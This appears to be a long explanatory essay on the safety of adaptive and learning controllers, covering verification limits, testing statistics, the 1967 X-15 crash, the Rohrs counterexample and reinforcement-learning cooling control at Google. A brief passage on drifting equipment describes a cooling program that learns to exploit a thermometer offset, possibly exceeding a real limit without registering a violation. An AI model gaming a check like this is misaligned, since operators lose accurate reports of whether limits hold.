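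A wrong model is harder to notice. In the drone problems, the equations of motion were a neural network trained to approximate a drone, so the proofs don't show how well that network matches a real one. Another set of problems in the competition concerned a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Because nobody can describe all possible camera images as simple ranges, the researchers used a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Nine solvers completed all 60 problems. Their proofs hold only for images the generator can produce, which may not include those taken through a dirty lens or in low sun.

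A proof also cannot cover a requirement that nobody wrote down. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties limits how often an advisory may reverse, although the networks did worse than the table on that measure. The properties also involve only one intruder. When there are several, the system combines the scores for each, and a combination of individually acceptable scores could still favour a bad turn. Julian and colleagues simulated ten aircraft that all stayed at least 5,564 feet apart, which is encouraging but only one example.

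### How much testing can prove

Unlike a proof, testing can use the real aircraft, with its rounding errors and sensors, and it may reveal a harm that nobody thought to specify. But it covers only the situations that occur during the test.

The 3/n bound for safety filters also applies to hours of operation, because the chance of seeing no failures in n hours at a rate of r per hour is e^(−r·n), which falls to 5% when r·n is about 3. Demonstrating the aviation limit for catastrophic failures takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous operation, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and any significant change to the software would restart the count.

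Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also find that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, still require excessive testing.

Testing is much more informative about harms that happen often. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars had 180. A count typically varies by chance by about its square root, here 13, so the reduction would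 be between 79% and 85% with 95% confidence. Chance clearly doesn't explain the reduction, but the comparison could still be biased, because Waymo made it and the result depends on which human drivers and roads count as comparable.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Roughly 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be normal over 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, only slightly below the average. The company would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death to demonstrate an 82% reduction.

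Both calculations assume that the cars will keep meeting the same conditions. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo says nobody was injured, so its injury statistics would not have revealed the problem.

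## The X-15 crash of 1967: a controller that adjusted itself in flight

Tests and proofs apply to a controller with the settings it had when engineers examined it, but an adaptive controller changes its settings as it operates. Honeywell's MH-96, installed in the rocket plane X-15-3, was one of the first adaptive controllers to fly. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe the crash as the only accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

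### Why the X-15-3 set its own gain

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. Its rocket could take it above 350,000 feet, and it glided back to land about 12 minutes after release. The tail surfaces steered the aircraft by pushing against the air, so the same movement had a strong effect at low altitude and almost none at the top of the flight. The controller's gain, the equivalent of the thermostat's K, determined how far the surfaces moved for a given error in the aircraft's rotation. A gain that suited thin air could make the loop unstable in dense air.

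Designers can store a suitable gain for each combination of speed and altitude, but then they need good aerodynamic data beforehand and reliable air measurements in flight. The US Air Force hoped to avoid both. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 did it. A simple built-in model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate in response to the pilot's stick. The controller compared this with the measured rotation and used the highest gain it could, because a high gain made the aircraft follow the model closely. It found that gain in three steps:

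1. A filter picked out small oscillations in the controller's commands, at the frequency where the loop would first become unstable.
2. If they were weaker than a preset level, the controller raised the gain.
3. If they were stronger, it lowered the gain.

The MH-96 was therefore designed to keep the gain close to the critical value, where a steady oscillation begins. Most designers keep the gain margin comfortably above 1, but the MH-96's target was about 1.

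### The earlier flights

The MH-96 flew 64 times before the accident. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s for most of the flight, and clearly better in thin air and on re-entry. It also coped with changes that nobody had designed it for, such as half an inch of experimental coating on one side of the tail.

The controller could hide faults in the same way. When one of two duplicate channels failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate. This kept the aircraft flying well but left the pilot unaware that the redundancy was gone. Pilots noticed only one of the ten electronic failures that occurred over the whole programme.

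The controller's main weakness was that it estimated how close it was to instability from an oscillation that other things could mimic or hide. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements resembled the start of instability, so the controller reduced the gain too far. On one flight, noise degraded the controller so much that the pilot switched to manual thrusters. During re-entry, play in the mechanical linkage hid the small oscillations, so the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had become too dense for it. NASA found that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time, usually without the pilot noticing.

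The tail surfaces also had a top speed of 26 degrees per second. To swing 5 degrees either way once a second, a surface has to reach 31 degrees per second, so it falls behind the command. This delay reduces the phase margin, so a loop that is stable for small movements can become unstable for large ones. A filter that kept the controller from shaking the tail at its natural frequency added more delay. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, a large demand in pitch could leave no movement available for roll. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights, when the pitch gain was far above its critical value.

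Some problems had causes other than the gain. Neil Armstrong strayed far from the planned course in 1962 while an automatic mode that held the angle of attack was opposing his stick commands, according to Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025) in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second. Adams left the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required tests of such equipment under flight conditions, because they did not consider it critical to the flight.

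The arcing caused several failures. Warning lights came on for the flight-data computer and the instruments, the data reaching the ground became erratic, and Adams reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers (the parts of the MH-96 that steadied the aircraft). He was rocking the wings for an experiment at the time. He banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

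Near the top of the climb, at about 266,000 feet, only small thrusters could turn the aircraft, and they were working intermittently. The MH-96 switched them on based on its gain, so noise that lowered the gain would explain the intermittent operation. Adams took direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick at 10:33:05, but did not correct the heading. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when using that stick, but forgot. Twenty seconds later, the ground controller told him he was a little high but in "real good shape". At 10:33:39 he said the controls felt "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

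According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), Adams lost control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. He came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the control surfaces began to swing back and forth at their maximum speed. They were still oscillating 17 seconds after that, when the aircraft started to break up.

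### What caused the spin and the break-up

Adams had recovered from the spin before the aircraft began to break up, so explanations of the accident are easier to compare if the two events are treated separately.

The 1968 investigators pointed to a heavy workload and vertigo as causes of the spin, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. They recommended a heading display in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They emphasise that he seems to have confused an instrument's two display modes, and that the ground team did not abort the flight despite several signs of trouble. They think the aircraft could very likely have been saved if the team had aborted. The timings support their account of the missed warnings, but nobody can confirm how Adams read the instrument.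 Their study still lists the controller's adaptive gain among the contributing factors and blames the oscillation for the destruction of the aircraft.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky attribute the loss of control to the adaptive system. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, spun and dived. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre despite the same failure.

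This simulation is weak evidence about the real accident. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings and relied on an account based on the radio conversation. They assumed the 80% loss and simulated it as permanent, whereas the real disturbance stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Their simulated aircraft did not recover from its spin, so the simulation cannot reproduce what happened after the real recovery. They also describe a limit on how far the tail surfaces could move but none on how fast, which leaves out the main suspected cause of the final oscillation. The new controller measured more variables and had a well-designed fixed controller underneath, so its success does not show which improvement mattered. Their conclusion that it would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely is much stronger than the evidence supports. The later *Adaptive Control and the NASA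 X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) is more cautious and examines how the original controller "might have led" to the crash.

The final oscillation might have occurred even without adaptation. A fixed gain of the same size could have made the loop unstable if filters delayed the commands and the tail surfaces could not move fast enough to follow them. But a more conservative controller might have had a lower gain at that moment. NASA reported in 1971 that the last flight repeated the earlier problem of saturated tail surfaces. In those earlier incidents, excessive gain was one of several causes.

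The speed limit is the best-supported explanation for the final oscillation. Adaptation may have done more harm earlier, if noise lowered the gain and switched off the thrusters while Adams still had time to correct the heading. (Orr took part in both the human-factors study and Dennehy and colleagues' engineering review, so NASA's two accounts are not independent.)

### Model-reference adaptive control

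The MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved the stability of a different approach, model-reference adaptive control, which adjusts the gain according to the difference between the process's actual response and a model of the desired one.

Take a process with one state x and a command u:

x′ = a·x + u

The constant a is unknown and may even make the process unstable. The designer wants x to behave like the model

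x_m′ = −3·x_m + 3·r

where r is the target. The controller uses the command u = 3·r − k·x. If a were known, the right gain would be k* = a + 3, which makes the two equations identical. Since it is not, the controller starts with a guess and adjusts it. With the error e = x − x_m, the rule is

k′ = γ·e·x

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If x is positive and above the model, for example, k rises and pulls x down harder.

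To prove that this works, add up the squared error and the squared distance of the gain from its right value:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

Subtracting the model from the process gives e′ = −3·e − (k − k*)·x. The rate of change of V is then

V′ = e·e′ + (k − k*)·k′/γ = −3·e² − (k − k*)·x·e + (k − k*)·e·x = −3·e²

The rule has this form so that the two terms with the unknown k* cancel. V never increases, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. V also cannot fall below zero, so the error must shrink to zero if the target is bounded.

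The proof shows that the error disappears, but not that k reaches k*. It also assumes that the equation for the process is complete. If a disturbance w is added to x′, then V′ = −3·e² + e·w, which can be positive whenever the error is smaller than a third of the disturbance. The gain can then drift away while the output looks almost perfect. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen gives an example in which the disturbance and the output both fade towards zero but the gain grows for ever.

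### The Rohrs counterexample

Charles Rohrs and three colleagues at MIT, including Michael Athans of the F-8C project, showed how such a drift can destroy a loop. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a process that its designer believes to be

y′ = −y + 2·u

The real process also contains a fast part, with transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds. The desired response is the same model as in the first example. The controller computes u = c·r − k·y and adapts both gains, starting from c = 1.14 and k = 0.65, with γ = 1.

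In the designer's model, every positive k is stable. With the fast part included, the growth rates of the loop are the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

and a standard test says that the loop is stable only if 229 + 458k is less than 31 × 259. This gives a limit of k = 17.0. At the start, k could therefore be 26 times larger before the loop failed, an excellent gain margin by any ordinary standard.

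The simulations below show how long that margin lasted. The sine wave frequencies are in radians per second, and the disturbance is added to the measured output.

| Target r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable within about 9 minutes |
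| 0 | Constant 3 | Unstable within about 19 minutes |

At a frequency of 16.1, the loop's delay amounts to half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the oscillation. Drift is more worrying because it does not require a particular frequency. In the fourth simulation, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady ripple while k rose slowly until the loop failed. The gain margin was 26 at the start and had disappeared nine minutes later, although the process had not changed.

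The drift occurs because the rule multiplies the error by the measured output. Both contain the disturbance, so the product contains its square. The square is never negative, so its effects on k add up over time. Halving the disturbance makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it.

In the 1983 version of their paper, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985, they would accept the algorithms where a stable backup controller or another "safety net" was available.

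The journal followed the 1985 paper with a commentary by the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström, who welcomed the paper's challenge to "the adaptive establishment" but thought its explanation missed part of the problem. A constant target can determine only one gain, and the controller was adjusting two. In this example, every pair with c = k + 0.5 gives the correct steady output, so the gains can drift along that line. The intended pair is k = 1 and c = 1.5, but k = 16 and c = 16.5 would work just as well until something disturbed the process. A sine wave in the target determines both gains, because the controller has to match its height and its timing. The sine wave also has to be slow enough for the designer's model to be accurate and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance.

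Åström's account explains the drift better and suggests a remedy. The original warning is still just as relevant, because many controllers spend most of their time holding a constant target.

### Remedies and their costs

Persistent excitation, which follows directly from Åström's argument, means continually adding a varied signal to the target so that the measurements always contain enough information to determine the gains. The controller must therefore keep disturbing the process it is supposed to hold steady, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but not in an aircraft close to its structural limits. Rohrs and colleagues call persistent excitation part of "a delicate engineering tradeoff", because a test signal at the wrong frequency can itself cause instability.

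A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough that a disturbance alone could have caused it. In the first-order example, if the disturbance never exceeds 0.3, adaptation should stop whenever the error is below 0.1. The controller then never removes errors of that size. The designer also has to know the largest possible disturbance in advance, because the drift returns if the estimate is too low.

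Projection keeps each gain within fixed bounds. With a limit of k = 10, the process in the counterexample would always have a gain margin of at least 1.7. But to choose that limit safely, the designer needs some knowledge of the fast part, and the adaptive controller was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. A single limit also works badly if the critical gain varies widely. On the X-15-3, a maximum low enough for dense air would have been too weak for the start of re-entry, where the high gain was most useful. The MH-96 did have maximum and minimum gains, but the critical value lay between them, and the gain still exceeded it.

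Slow adaptation reduces the drift in proportion to γ, but only postpones the failure if the disturbance continues. It also makes the controller slower to respond to real changes. Fast adaptation is risky because, as Nguyen shows, the delay a standard model-reference controller can tolerate shrinks to zero as γ increases. In one example, a delay of 2 milliseconds was enough to make the controller unstable.

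Several newer methods add a term that pulls the gains back when they grow. Nguyen's version raised the tolerable delay in that example to 0.28 seconds, even with unlimited adaptation speed, but the output settled at 1.5 instead of the target of 1. That trade-off would not be worthwhile in most applications. A smaller correction term would reduce both the error and the tolerable delay. Nguyen acknowledges that some danger remains with such methods if engineers do not fully know what is missing from the model. The modern controller that survived the simulated X-15 failure also limited its adaptive gains, and its proof of stability depended on stated limits for the control surfaces.

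The simplest remedy is to switch adaptation off when the signals contain too little information. Åström recommends monitoring for this, on the principle "don't fit a model to bad data". The controller then keeps its last settings, so it cannot adjust to changes in the process until adaptation resumes. Those settings also need to be safe, because freezing a gain that has already drifted too high will not restore the stability margin.

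A backup controller with fixed gains avoids that problem if engineers have tested it over the whole operating range. The X-15-3 could fly without the MH-96, and Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But the pilot had to disengage it just after recovering from a spin at several times the speed of sound, and he had 24 seconds before the aircraft began to break up.

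## Google's cooling systems: a controller that learns on a working plant

Unlike the X-15's MH-96, which adjusted a few gains by a fixed rule, Google's cooling controllers learn from millions of measurements and keep learning while they run the plant. Their two advantages over the X-15 are that a cooling plant changes over minutes and that an ordinary control system is always ready to take over.

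Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Large data centres remove it with chillers, which cool water by refrigeration, and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors, mostly by evaporating water. Operators set temperatures and flow rates and decide how many machines to run. The best combination depends on the weather and how hard the servers are working.

### From advice to direct control

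*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version, which Google built with its AI laboratory DeepMind. Neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended change would not break an operating limit. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

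In tests at a working data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% and the PUE overhead (the part above 1) by 15%. At a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in the overhead would lower the site's total electricity use by about 1.6%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40% figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

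PUE is also a risky objective. Suppose the computers use 100 kilowatts and everything else uses 12, for a PUE of 1.12. If the controller lets the air get warmer, the fans inside the servers work harder. The computers might then use 103 kilowatts and everything else 10. The PUE falls to 1.10, although the site now uses 113 kilowatts instead of 112.

Operators found that carrying out the program's recommendations took too much effort, so Google let it control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the program reads the sensors, predicts the energy use of many possible actions and chooses the one that should use the least energy within its safety limits (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). It rejects any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action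 against its own limits. If the program breaks a limit, the system switches automatically and smoothly to a neutral state, and operators can return to the ordinary control rules at any time.

Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Because the comparison is with the past, other changes at the sites could account for some of the 30%. The designers had confined the program to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

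### The trials in two commercial buildings

A later experiment compared the two kinds of control side by side. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the program to a university's chiller plant and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the reward was the plant's energy use with a minus sign. Every five minutes, the program did the following:

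1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. All of them satisfied 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks, trained from different starting points, predicted the energy use and 24 measured quantities for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
3. The program discarded any combination unless, for every limited quantity, average prediction + α × spread ≤ limit. The spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions, and α was 1.
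4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adding the spread as a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it explored, favouring combinations that looked promising but uncertain.
5. The building's management system checked the choice and could change it.

The first set of limits is much firmer than the second. A program can guarantee that it never requests water warmer than 52 °F, but whether a room stays cool also depends on the weather and the accuracy of the networks. Even if the spread matched the true error exactly and the errors followed a bell curve, a combination at the very edge of the filter would break the limit 16% of the time. With α = 3 that would fall to 0.1%, but the program would have fewer combinations to choose from. A fixed rule decided how many chillers to run, because chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two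 hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The ordinary controller ran each plant until an operator switched the learning program on. That controller took over again if the program broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permissible combination. Google or its partner Trane, a building-systems company, could also switch the program off. Only Trane could switch it back on, by hand, so the switch was latched, like those that prevent chattering in run-time assurance.

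Over three months, the two controllers ran the plants on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the first two hours after each handover. The learning program cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with the ordinary controller. This is better evidence than the 2018 comparison. Engineers had also tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, which made it a stronger baseline than usual.

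In the published results for one site, the program kept within its limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller. Some violations occurred because the limits were too tight for either to meet. The facility managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but had never had to list them all in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left the program with no permissible setting.

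The reward counted only the chiller plant's energy use. It omitted the energy used by the fans that blow air over the cold pipes elsewhere in the building, and those fans may have to work harder if the water is warmer. It also omitted water use. One of the best strategies the program found was to run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less, which saves electricity but may evaporate more water.

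### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent reports come from the companies that built or sold the controllers. In *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), Meta reports average reductions of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water use in one pilot region. FLUIX AI (2026) let its software control the cooling of a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months, within limits the operators set. It reports no breaches of the site's service agreements and uses a model to estimate savings of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, or about 17 kilowatts on average. According to Phaidra's *News & announcements*, the company worked with CoreWeave and Applied Digital in March 2026 on controlling the liquid cooling of Nvidia's AI computers.

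The most informative recent test is in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The controller learned from existing records before it ran the cooling at a commercial data centre. Zhan and colleagues report that it saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments without violating any safety or operating limits. By the 3/n rule for tests without failures, this shows with 95% confidence that violations occur less than about 1.5 times per 1,000 hours, which still allows about 13 a year.

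Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to other operators in assessing their own sites. A plant with badly chosen settings has more room for improvement than a well-tuned one. The review *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms.

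### Learning where the limit is

To save the most energy, a cooling controller has to work close to its temperature limits, and it learns most about a limit from measurements taken near it. But a controller learning on a working plant can't experiment freely. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, observes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had a simulator in which they can try anything at almost no cost.

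Records from the ordinary controllers in the Google trials were poor training data because those controllers followed fixed rules and had hardly ever changed many of the settings. Networks trained on these records predicted the recorded outcomes well, but their predictions did not depend on the settings at all, so they were useless for choosing new ones. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the result with what engineers expected. They eventually discarded the ordinary controllers' data, although there was ten times as much of it, and trained only on data from the learning program.

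*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes introducing a liquid-cooling controller cautiously, starting in a simulator. The controller then runs in "shadow mode" at a real data centre, where engineers log its decisions without carrying them out. After that, it takes over a small, non-critical part of the plant. Engineers can spot bad decisions in shadow mode, but they can't see what effect a new setting would have had.

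Safe Bayesian optimisation is a method for trying new settings gradually. Suppose a server room is at 22 °C when the cooling water is at 10 °C, and the room must not exceed 27 °C. Warmer water saves energy. The controller believes that each extra degree of water temperature warms the room by b degrees, where b is about 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. It may raise the water temperature by x degrees only if an upper estimate of the room temperature stays within the limit:

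22 + x × (mean of b + 2 × standard deviation of b) ≤ 27

At first the bracket is 1.6, so x can be at most 3.1. The controller tries x = 3 and measures 24.7 °C, which suggests that b is 0.9. If the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, this estimate of b has a standard deviation of 0.3/3 = 0.1. The controller averages the old and new estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance:

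mean = (11.1 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.9) / 111.1 = 0.91

standard deviation = 1/√111.1 = 0.095

The bracket is now 1.10, and x can go up to 4.5. If the next measurement also suggests 0.9, the limit on x rises to 4.9. The true limit would be 5.6, so the controller approaches it from below in smaller and smaller steps.

The controller would have learned much less from a smaller first trial. At x = 1, the same thermometer error would have made the estimate of b three times as uncertain, and the next permitted value would have been 3.6 instead of 4.5.

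If the stated uncertainty is right, a setting at the edge of the permitted range has a 2.3% chance of making the room too hot. But the calculation also assumes that room temperature rises in a straight line with water temperature. Suppose the room's fans reach full speed at x = 4, after which each further degree of water temperature warms the room by 3 degrees. At x = 4.5, which the rule permits, the room reaches 27.1 °C. Practical versions usually replace the straight line with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from the settings already tried. This makes a sudden bend less dangerous, but engineers still have to assume how quickly the temperature can change between settings.

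### Why a limit on average cost is not enough

Reinforcement learning often treats safety as a limit on a second quantity. In a constrained Markov decision process, the next state depends on the current state and the action, and each step brings a reward r and a safety cost c. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r and J_c are the expected totals of reward and cost, and d is the most cost the designer will tolerate. Each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ slightly below 1. The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

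min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)]

The learning algorithm raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below d. Suppose overheating the room for an hour saves electricity worth 5 units of reward and adds 1 unit of cost. The controller gains by overheating at λ = 4 but not at λ = 6. It learns not to overheat the room partly by doing so while λ is too low, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

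The limit also applies to an average. Suppose a room may exceed its temperature limit by 0.02 degrees on average over all hours. One controller exceeds it by half a degree in one hour out of 25, and another by 20 degrees in one hour out of 1,000. Both average 0.02 degrees, but the first would barely affect the servers, while the second might shut them down almost nine times a year. Discounting also gives less weight to later harm. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, overheating tomorrow counts only 6% as much as overheating now.

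A designer could limit the average over the worst thousandth of hours instead, which would be 0.5 degrees for the first controller and 20 for the second. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) use a regular controller to minimise the running cost and a separate emergency controller to maximise the chance of staying in the safe set. They train the emergency controller against the worst actions the regular one could take, so its protection does not depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions.

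### Filters, penalties and predictive control compared

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) compared several approaches on 11 simulated tasks, most of which involved walking or running robots, while an opponent tried to push each robot into a violation. They trained each method five times and tested each trained version 300 times. The table gives the average penalty for violations per test run.

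| Method | Tasks with an average cost of 0.00 | Highest average cost on any task |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues' method, which learns safety and performance together | 7 of 11 | 0.03 |
| Safety filter | 7 of 11 | 0.35 |
| Projection onto the cost limit (PCPO) | 2 of 11 | 1.00 |
| Lagrangian penalty (SAC-Lag) | 2 of 11 | 17.06 |
| Lagrangian penalty (PPO-Lag) | 0 of 11 | 152.87 |

The last figure has a standard deviation of 341 across the five training runs. One run with a cost of about 760 and four with none would produce almost exactly that, so an engineer who trained the controller only once would probably have seen no problem. The safety filter was far more reliable than the penalties but earned less reward than the new method on ten of the tasks, and only about a quarter as much on one of them. The new method's guarantee holds for small problems that fit in a table, but Rao and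 colleagues acknowledge that the neural networks needed for larger tasks break it. Walking robots are also very different from chillers, though the limited evidence from cooling is consistent with these results. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites work in which a controller first imitated an existing one, and a second step then corrected its unsafe actions. This led to far fewer temperature violations than putting penalties in the reward.

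Luo and colleagues also chose a filter over penalties, partly because they found it very hard to decide how large the penalty for each violation should be. But a filter depends on accurate predictions. In *From Learning to Safety*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that if engineers learn both a model of the process and a description of its safe set from data, the errors in the two compound. Their method instead learns a single function that evaluates each action in each state, without a separate model.

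Learning-based predictive control is model predictive control with a learned model, which the controller improves as measurements arrive. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that used this approach on one of Google's server floors and learned to regulate the temperature and airflow safely within a few hours. The method needs much less data than pure trial and error, especially if the model has some physics built in. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) explains how designers can force a learned model to obey conservation laws, so that a model of a cooling plant could never predict that heat disappears.

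With a fixed filter, learning changes only what the main controller requests, but in predictive control it can also move the boundary of the safe set. Suppose a room can warm by between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees before extra cooling takes effect. To stay below 27 °C, the controller must keep the room at 25.5 °C or lower. If new data narrow the range to between 0.6 and 1.0 degrees, the boundary rises to 26 °C and every earlier plan is still safe. If they instead shift it to between 1.4 and 1.8 degrees, the boundary drops to 25.2 °C. A room at 25.5 °C is then outside the safe set even though the room hasn't changed, and the planner may find no valid plan.

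Accepting only updates that narrow the range keeps the old safety proof intact, but it is dangerous if the plant has changed, because the old range is then wrong. A better arrangement uses two models. The learned model predicts energy use and can change every day, while a fixed model with a generous allowance for error checks the limits. If the learned model is wrong, the controller wastes energy but does not overheat the room, as long as the allowance still covers the real plant. When measurements fall outside the allowance, the controller should hand over to the ordinary system so that engineers can find out why.

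### Drifting equipment and retrained networks

Cooling plants change over time. Luo and colleagues describe how scale and dirt reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, until a cleaning restores it at once. Sensor readings also drift slowly, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors.

In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The program learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still measure 45 °F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is right if the chiller's thermometer was wrong. But if the main thermometer read 2 °F too low, the program had learned to exceed the real limit without registering a violation. Recalibrating the chiller's thermometer could also cause trouble, because a setting of 47 °F would then produce water at 47 °F until the program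 learned to lower the setting, and it receives only about 300 new examples a day.

A controller that trains on its own data also influences what it can learn. If it stops using a setting because a dirty chiller made that setting too hot, it may never collect the data showing that cleaning has made the setting safe again. That mistake only wastes energy. The more serious problem is that a successful filter keeps the plant away from violations, so the networks get fewer and fewer recent examples of what happens near the limits. Exploration helps, but in the Google trials the filter limited exploration too.

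The program retrained its networks every day, so a proof about one day's networks would not have applied to the next day's. Ordinary code enforced the 59 limits on the settings whatever the networks predicted, but the 24 limits on measured quantities depended on the retrained networks' predictions. Instead of proofs, Luo and colleagues relied on tests of a few dozen known relationships, such as how energy use changes with the number of chillers. A new model's average error on these was the main criterion for deploying it.

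### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators have traditionally approved fixed products. Three sets of rules now explicitly cover products that learn, and they differ greatly in how they would treat daily retraining.

The US Food and Drug Administration is the most permissive of the three. Since the law changed in December 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the agency's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. The plan can cover automatic updates, so a learning controller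 in a medical device could retrain every day if the plan specified the data, the tests and the score a new version must reach. The protection depends on the quality of those tests, because the agency does not review each new version.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust throughout their lives. For systems that keep learning in use, it also requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which is the feedback problem of a controller that trains on its own data. Under Article 43, much as under the American plan, changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification and do not require a new assessment. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European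 Commission proposed moving the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and lifts.

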